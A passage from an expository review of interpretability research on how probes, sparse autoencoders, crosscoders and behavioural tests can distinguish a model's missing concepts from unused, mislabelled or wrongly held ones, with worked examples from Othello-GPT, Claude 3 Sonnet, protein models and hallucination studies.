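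$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies, then probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that quantity, not because the representation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, while $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82.

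Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, reports a null result close to the 52% above. Sion tested whether a language model's state, just before it chooses a route through a small world described in text, contains information about the routes it doesn't choose. Sion built pairs of worlds in which the model's choice and the vectors for two rejected candidates stayed the same, and only the candidate that led onward differed. A decoder that used only the choice and those vectors could not beat 50%. The probe, which could also use the model's state before it answered, scored 52.1% over 141 families of worlds, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.18). Although the probe had passed its positive controls, Sion declines to conclude that the representation is absent.

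An earlier probe in the same study failed, scoring 0.020 on a paired test, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice scored 0.195. The model had read that same text, so there was information for the probe to find. The low score is therefore better evidence about the probe than about the model.

*Representation in large language models* argues that when every attempted probe fails, we have strong but defeasible evidence that the information isn't there. That seems too strong a claim about information in the strict sense, given the injectivity theorem, but fair for information in a form those probes could use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally states the asymmetry between differing and matching outputs. If a probe gives different outputs for two states, the states differ. If it gives the same output, the states may still differ, unless the probe preserves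 every difference between states. A linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers returns a single number, so it ignores any change along the other 4,095 directions.

The remaining explanation is that the examiner labelled the examples in terms the model doesn't use. This happened in one of the best-known probing studies.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as C5 and D6, without the board or the rules, and the network learned to predict the next move.

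On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games couldn't explain this, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. They asked whether the network was keeping track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%. Probes on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, had error rates of about 27%, so training seemed to have added little. They then tried probes with one hidden layer. On the random network these were hardly better than the linear ones, but on the trained network the error rate fell to 1.7%. They concluded that the network did represent the board, though not in a simple linear form.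 They also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a changed disc, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, so a black disc counted as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Linear probes reached 75% accuracy with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones.

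The exclusive-or explains why the labels made so much difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move, and $t$ be 1 if it is Black's turn. The disc is black exactly when $m = t$. A network can store both $m$ and $t$ linearly, yet a linear probe may still do no better than chance at telling black discs from white. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. If it got all of those right and guessed the colours of the discs, it would score about 75%, which is where the linear probes levelled off.

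The original probes gave the correct result for the concept they tested, since Othello-GPT has no good linear code for "black". It was a mistake to conclude from this that the model has no linear code for the board. The nonlinear probe provided a clue, because when a slightly more complex probe does far better than a linear one, the network may represent a related concept that doesn't match the labels. But this clue is available only when some probe succeeds, and there is no complete list of other ways to label a board.

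The result has held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board.

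### When a probe succeeds too easily

A powerful probe can find things that simple probes miss, but given enough examples, it can also learn the task itself, whether or not the model did.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

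| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three do equally well on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

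Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe, though, because a probe can memorise the control task's random tags only if the model's states make words easy to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one.

Newer studies design their controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from states taken at different points in a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied along the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same point, which preserved each point's success rate but removed any other link between the states and success. The real probes beat these controls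 in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found apparent signs of social emotion. The paper warns that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce findings about random networks that are as plausible as those about trained ones. In the Othello study, the nonlinear result was convincing because the probe's error rate stayed above 25% on the random network but fell to 1.7% on the trained one.

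A random network still passes on much of the input, and the input alone may be enough to work out the answer. Garg therefore computed floors from the text alone for several published probes. One set of probes read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short strings of words or letters in the conversation got 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the result can't show whether the model represents them. For black and white discs in Othello, Garg computed a floor of 0.80 by using who placed each disc and ignoring flips. A linear probe scored 0.74, so $U = (0.74 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = -0.30$. For "mine" and "yours", the probe covered 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

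### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a selective probe that scores well above its floor may detect information that the model doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues tested this in Othello-GPT by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations for a square that held one of the opponent's discs. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on a board with that disc flipped. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. In the second half of games, the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable, so it may use a shortcut there. The intervention still changed its predicted moves in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

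A common alternative is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If the network also uses the second copy, its performance won't change, and the examiner will wrongly conclude that it doesn't need $y$. In every case Jiang tested, a probe retrained after the deletion was about as accurate as before. When Jiang erased the information more thoroughly, representations that had looked unused turned out to matter for most of the task.

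### Finding a wrong value

A probe that passes these tests can help identify misrepresentation, because its result can be compared with both the model's answer and the facts. When a model calls a true statement false, a probe for truth can give three main results.

| The statement is | The probe reads | The model answers | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Unused representation, or misuse |
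| True | False | False | Misrepresentation |
| True | No better than chance on such statements | False | No representation, or a missed one |

Laubrock found the fault in the table's top row in several base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The test used pairs of simple negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models made little use of the difference in their answers. Later training repaired the answers. Laubrock then copied internal states between the base and later-trained versions of four models. From about the middle of the network onwards, the states that transferred the repair were those at the positions after the statement, where the model works towards its answer.

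Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B leaned more towards "AI" for human chat messages than for AI ones, even though probes separated the texts well. The probes' success doesn't establish that these models represent who wrote a text but use that information wrongly, because a simple count of word frequencies separated the texts just as well. Gemma and Qwen probes trained on newspaper articles also got the chat messages the wrong way round. The models' states contain useful cues, but "written by an AI" may not be a single concept in them.

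*Hidden knowledge* is what a model represents about facts but doesn't express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The scores can be external, such as the probability the model gives an answer, or internal, from a linear probe on the model's internal states. The study collected 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with internal scores than with external ones, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

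For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A test based only on the model's answers would have counted these as cases where the model didn't know the answer. They call for some caution because the researchers had to add the correct answer by hand, and a probe could pick up on any difference in form between it and the answers the model wrote.

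Misrepresentation is harder to establish than hidden knowledge because truth probes are trained on labels from an atlas or an encyclopedia, not from the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. If a model has wrongly learned that this is true, training will still push the probe to output "false". The probe then learns to correct the model's mistakes, which the examiner wants to find. It seems safer to train on statements that the model almost certainly has right and save the doubtful ones for the test.

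The probe must then work on new statements. *Representation in large language models* describes truth probes that failed on negated statements, probably because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Training on a wider range of statements helps. Garg reports that probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% to 99% on negated statements about translation, while a classifier that saw only the text scored at chance.

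Implanting a false claim in a model is one way to test whether a probe tracks what the model represents as true or what is actually true. Researchers write many documents set in a world where the claim holds, then train the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models took up the claim more strongly when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly, and that looking realistic mattered much less. If the model has accepted the claim, a probe that tracks the model should read "true", while one that detects only real facts should read "false". A "false" reading would still need interpreting, because the model might repeat the claim without representing it the way it represents other facts.

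Most truth probes also have only two answers, so they can't show that a model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. Ordinary probes often labelled them true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had given those probes a way to abstain. The probes also confidently labelled words such as "the" and "city", which came too early in the sentence for there to be anything true or false.

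Their alternative has separate detectors for *true*, *false* and *neither*, and searches the whole statement for the words that matter. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the two-answer probes and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for *true* and *false* were not opposites, so a low score for *true* does not imply a high score for *false*. Pushing the activations along the *true* direction raised the probability of correct continuations more than that of random ones, which suggests that the models use this direction.

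A probe that can label statements *true*, *false* or *neither* comes close to distinguishing facts a model lacks from facts it has wrong. If a true statement is labelled *false*, that suggests the model misrepresents the fact, while *neither* suggests it has no information about the subject. But the invented statements used as examples of *neither* contain unfamiliar names, so the probe could learn to recognise odd names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these statements need more validation, and suggest testing with real facts that became known only after a model's training ended.

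## Missing and dead features in sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the dictionary's entries *features* and work out afterwards what each one responds to. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary, so researchers can't treat the dictionary as a complete list of the model's concepts.

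Suppose an examiner searches an SAE's dictionary for the London borough of Camden and finds no entry. The model may have no representation of Camden, or it may have one that the SAE missed because it used its entries for other things. The dictionary may also contain thousands of *dead features*, which never activate on any input. These don't correspond to Camden or any other concept, and their number depends on the size of the dictionary and how well the SAE fits the model's activations.

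### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of the time. For an activation $x$, feature $i$ has the strength

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and the SAE reconstructs the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ determine when the feature activates, and $d_i$ is the direction it then contributes. Training minimises the average of

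$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which encourages the SAE to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Another common design, the *TopK* SAE, replaces the second term with a rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

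This loss has no term for concepts. People, or another language model, label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" when they read the passages that activate it most and find the bridge in all of them.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

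### Why features die

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. All three dictionaries describe the same layer of Claude. Dead features can't be gaps in what Claude can represent, because larger dictionaries had millions more of them while the model stayed the same. Some may not be dead, since a feature for something that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably not activate on a sample of 10 million.

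The share of dead features varies just as much between models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On the protein model ESM3, 20% to 80% died, depending on the layer.

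Simon and colleagues traced most of this to a constant offset in the activations. Let $\mu$ be the average activation. Before training, an SAE's biases are zero and each $w_i$ is a random direction of length 1, so a feature's value before the ReLU is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is a fixed shift, and the second depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that coordinate gets an extra 10 every time, so it is always on. With a weight of −0.01, it loses 10 every time, and no ordinary input can lift it above zero.

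The sizes of the shift and the signal determine what share of features start out dead. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction's projection onto a fixed vector of length $L$ is roughly normal, with standard deviation $L/\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across features. The signal's standard deviation across inputs is about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate.

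Now test the SAE on $N$ inputs. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. We expect only one input in the whole test to produce a signal more than $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations above its average. A feature is therefore dead, to a good approximation, if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and gives

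$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

With 100,000 test inputs, $C$ is 4.26. If $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives $\Phi(-4.26)$, or about 0.001%. If $\gamma = 4.26$, it gives $\Phi(-1)$, about 16%, and if $\gamma = 15$, it gives $\Phi(-0.284)$, about 39%. The figure cannot pass 50%, because half of all random directions point towards $\mu$ and half away from it.

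AlphaFold3's $\gamma$ is about 15, so 39% is well short of what happened there. The rest comes from the TopK rule. With a large offset, the features that point most directly towards $\mu$ win the competition on every input, and others never make the top $k$ even when they are above zero. For a dictionary of $n$ features, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

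For $k = 64$ and $n = 8192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and at $\gamma = 15$ the result is 98%, the same share that Simon and colleagues measured on AlphaFold3 before training.

Training revives some of these features, but slowly. A dead feature contributes nothing to the output, so training does not correct it directly. A feature stuck below zero can recover only when the SAE's bias $b$, which this design subtracts from the input, moves towards $\mu$ and cancels the offset. In three models with a high $\gamma$, including AlphaFold3, the bias had moved less than 0.3% of the way to $\mu$ after 100,000 training steps.

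Across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and DNA models, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of initial death rates with correlations of 0.82 for features stuck below zero and 0.89 for those outcompeted by other features. The first formula overestimates deaths in some layers of ESM3, where occasional extreme activations keep alive features that would be dead if activations were normally distributed.

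If the offset causes the deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. This step, *mean-centering*, cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. It failed on Evo1, a DNA model, where 73% of features were still dead after centering. Four of the 4,096 independent directions in Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance, so features aligned with those four always activate instead of the others. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction reduced the share of dead features to zero.

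Mean-centering also changed which concepts an examiner would have found. Simon and colleagues checked ESM3's dictionaries for 187 known biological concepts, counting a concept as found if a single feature detected it well. An ordinary dictionary of 8,192 features had 73 of them, while a mean-centered one had 127, and even a mean-centered one a quarter of the size had 100. ESM3 was the same in each case, so someone relying on the ordinary dictionary could have reported as absent at least 54 concepts that a better-fitted SAE would have revealed. Dead features reflect a poor fit between the SAE and the activations, and they matter to a search for missing concepts only because they waste dictionary entries that could have represented something.

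### The missing London boroughs

A dictionary's live features can also miss things the model knows. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. They then looked for the boroughs in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it, had Claude describe what the five most strongly active features respond to, and asked a person whether any description picked out that borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

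The model's answers serve as a positive control here, since it couldn't list the boroughs without some internal state that leads to each name. The missing 40% are therefore evidence about the SAE. (It read only one layer, so some of what the model uses to name boroughs may also be elsewhere.)

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each, and compared how often their names appeared in text with whether the dictionaries had features for them. The chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

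$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}.$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was a little below one mention per 12 million tokens. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably take about a billion live features.

They speculate that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a language appears roughly $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with $n$ live features represents roughly the $n$ most common concepts, the rarest of them will have a frequency proportional to $1/n$. The toy networks that ignored their less important features had a similar shortage of room, but there the network itself dropped the features, whereas here only the dictionary drops them.

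This reading is open to doubt because the SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's training data. A concept that is rare in one is rare in the other, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which rarity causes features to be missing. If only the SAE's data matters, the missing features are purely a limitation of the SAE. If Claude's training data also matters, some rare concepts may lack a feature because Claude represents them only weakly. Training an SAE on text full of rare concepts would help separate these explanations. Claude can list the boroughs, so weak representation is unlikely to fully explain the missing borough features.

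Templeton and colleagues also warn that a dictionary can represent something without having a single feature for it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would together pick out New York City. Similarly, Camden might appear as a combination of features for London, local government and a well-known market. An examiner who checks features one at a time would miss it.

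### Concepts spread over several features

Larger dictionaries often split a concept into several features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An examiner can usually spot this because the new features have similar directions and related meanings.

A less visible problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Suppose a model represents "London" by a direction $u$ and "Camden" by a direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Text about London in general gives the activation $u$, and text about Camden gives $u + v$, since Camden is in London.

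The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On text about Camden, both features are active with strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. But the SAE can instead use the combined direction $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ for its Camden feature. That feature reconstructs the activation by itself with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The London feature can then use the weights $u - v$, so that its strength is 1 on general London text and $1 - 1 = 0$ on text about Camden. The SAE still reconstructs the activations for both kinds of text perfectly.

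The London feature no longer fires on Camden. An examiner who relied on the feature would conclude that the model doesn't treat Camden as part of London, although the direction $u$ is in the activation at full strength and a linear probe for it would find it.

Other concepts don't fit single features because they vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that a model arranges along curves and surfaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and years, temperatures and colours also form smooth shapes. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions shifted smoothly from one day to the other.

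SAEs of five designs all split each of these shapes across multiple features. For calendar years, most of them learned some features that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. None of these features stands for "1987" or for "year". Reconstructing a shape took many more features than it had dimensions, because the features overlapped and were partly redundant.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the pieces by grouping features whose activity is related. Their method estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for its links with the other features. It correctly grouped the features for temperature and those for colour without using labels. Comparing the features' directions worked much worse, because features that cover different parts of a curve may point in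 different directions. The researchers still call their method a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

A concept may also be missing from the reconstruction altogether. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict this error, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

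The linear function explained a surprisingly large share of the variance in the error, between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. The SAEs were therefore consistently failing to capture particular directions in the activations, and those directions could hold ordinary concepts that a linear probe can read.

Larger dictionaries reduced this predictable part, but in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of features active at once was held fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. The gap is modest, but it suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could find.

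When the researchers replaced activations with their reconstructions, the model's predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. So a concept with no entry in the dictionary could still be in the error and affect the output. An examiner looking for a particular concept can test whether it is in the error by training an ordinary probe on $x - \hat{x}$.

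### Concepts that seemed new in a chat model

Researchers have also used dictionaries to claim directly that a model lacks a concept, by comparing the model before and after further training. A *crosscoder* is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry has a single strength $f_j$ for a given input but two directions, one for each model. If an entry's direction in one model shrinks to zero length, only the other model appears to have the concept.

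Earlier work had found many such entries when it compared a base model with the chat model made from it, and had suggested that these were concepts the chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 entries that appeared only in the chat model. Most of them were artifacts of the training penalty, which for each entry is proportional to

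$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

This penalty can hide a concept that the base model represents weakly. Hold the entry's strength at 1, and suppose the concept has size $a$ in the base model while the crosscoder gives it a direction of length $\ell$. The relevant part of the loss is $(a - \ell)^2 + \lambda \ell$, which is lowest at

$$\ell = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

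With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of size 1 comes out at 0.9, but one of size 0.08 comes out at exactly zero. The crosscoder then shows no trace of the smaller concept in the base model, and that concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

A concept can also look new when it is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder may learn one entry for the chat model and another for the base model instead of a single shared entry. If both are active on the same inputs, the total penalty is the same as for a shared entry, so training does not favor sharing. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

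To detect both problems, they took each entry's direction in the chat model and calculated how much of it best fits the base model's activations, then divided that by how much best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 entries failed this test.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of inputs, with no penalty on the length of the directions. Weak concepts no longer shrink to zero, and storing one concept as two entries uses two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed. They include one that responds when a user states something false and one that responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings.

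These entries also affected behaviour. The researchers split the 3,176 entries that looked most specific to the chat model into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few words of an answer, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%.

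Even a genuine chat-only entry doesn't prove that the base model lacked the concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that the base model already had but that now responds to different inputs.

### Finding concepts that nobody listed

SAEs are much better at finding concepts than at ruling them out. For example, Templeton and colleagues used one to find a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas in Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept they might never have thought to train a probe for. They asked the model to forget a word. The model can't delete anything from the conversation it is reading, but it answered that it had forgotten the word. The conflict feature was among those active just before that answer. When the researchers forced this feature to twice its maximum strength, the model revealed the word and explained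 that it couldn't forget it.

Templeton and colleagues also compared several features with directions they calculated by subtraction from the same few examples. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. They acknowledge that the comparison favours SAEs when examples are scarce. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples might do better.

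With their grouping method, Bhalla and colleagues also found a new shape besides the ones they already knew about. It tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

An SAE also avoids the mistake made in the first study of Othello-GPT, because researchers don't have to decide in advance whether the discs are "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". But it can still miss most of the board. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT, although linear probes can recover the board from that network almost perfectly.

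### What image generators leave out

A dictionary can also reveal gaps in a model it wasn't trained on. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for things that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web, and gave the captions to four generators trained on that collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They ran the real and generated images through the encoder DINOv2 and used an SAE with 32,000 features to list the concepts in each.

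For concept $k$, let $r_k$ be the feature's average activation on the real images and $g_k$ its average on the generated ones. The score is

$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_k - r_k)}},$$

which is 0.5 when the two averages match. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept *suppressed* if its score is below 0.1 and *exaggerated* if it is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four generators shared some gaps, but others appeared in only one. Kandinsky, for instance, left out pans that the other three drew. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated strongly (0.82), but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated much less with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors,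 possibly in part because the generators saw too few examples.

This helps find what a generator gets wrong without a list of concepts to check. But it measures the generator's output, not its representations. The SAE reads DINOv2's activations for a finished picture, and Bohacek and colleagues treat the generator as a black box. If bird feeders are missing from the pictures, the generator may never have formed the concept. Or it may have a good representation that the caption failed to trigger, or one that the later steps of generation don't use.

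The problem may also lie in the caption. If a photograph of garden birds includes a feeder that the caption doesn't mention, a generator that leaves out the feeder has followed its instructions. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest differences between individual pairs of images to vague or inaccurate captions. In other pairs, the caption described the concept clearly and the generator still didn't draw it. They take this to suggest that some concepts are beyond a generator's abilities. A single caption is weak evidence for that, since the same generator might draw a bird feeder if the caption were worded differently.

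Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary also misses some concepts. If DINOv2 or the SAE represents a concept poorly, the comparison will miss it, however badly the generators draw it. Very rare concepts may also hardly appear in a sample of 10,000 images, although the generators seem most likely to get those wrong.

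## Behavioural tests that separate ignorance from error

Outsiders who study the strongest commercial models can usually see only the outputs. If two prompts differ in one respect and the answers reliably change with it, the model is making a distinction, and something inside it must vary too. Unchanged answers have several possible explanations. The model may have lost the information, never formed the concept, or formed a representation that it doesn't use. The car that drives through red lights, for example, could have a greyscale camera, no variable for lamp colour, or a planner that ignores the variable. Behavioural tests try to resolve this ambiguity by changing the conditions until a distinction shows in the outputs.

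### Asking the same question six times

A language model that states a falsehood may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer but produce a different one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these cases by asking models the same questions repeatedly. They gave three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, short trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as lacking the knowledge if none of its six answers matched the reference answer, and as having it if all six did. They set the remaining questions aside.

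*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same models, reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly every time and 30.6% incorrectly every time, which leaves only 3.4% that it answered correctly some of the time.

The 2024 study then asked the known questions again under four different prompts. One told the model to be truthful and precise. Another put the request in the voice of an invented character. A third, with deliberate typos, told a story about Bob, the weaker of two students, who needs only half marks to pass a test. The fourth placed three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the question. Under these prompts, the models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be truthful caused some. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national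 animal, but after that instruction it named the Arctic fox.

Errors on known questions were easier to correct than the others. Adding a sentence that asked for factual answers despite any mistakes in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions and at most 3.2% of the others. *HACK* used steering, which takes the average difference between the model's states for correct and incorrect answers and adds it to the activations. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the others. Simhi and colleagues think this validates the split, because steering supplies no facts and can only help a model that already has them.

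Part of that contrast would probably appear with any repair. A question enters the known group because the model almost always answers it correctly, so nearly any disturbance to the one prompt that went wrong might restore the right answer. The model has no such tendency to return to the right answer on questions in the other group. Steering in random directions would show how much of the improvement comes from disturbance alone.

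Simhi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal states to distinguish between correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. It scored 60% to 70% when the prompt contained wrong examples and around 50% under the milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. The states therefore contain some information about which kind of error occurred, but too little to diagnose a single answer.

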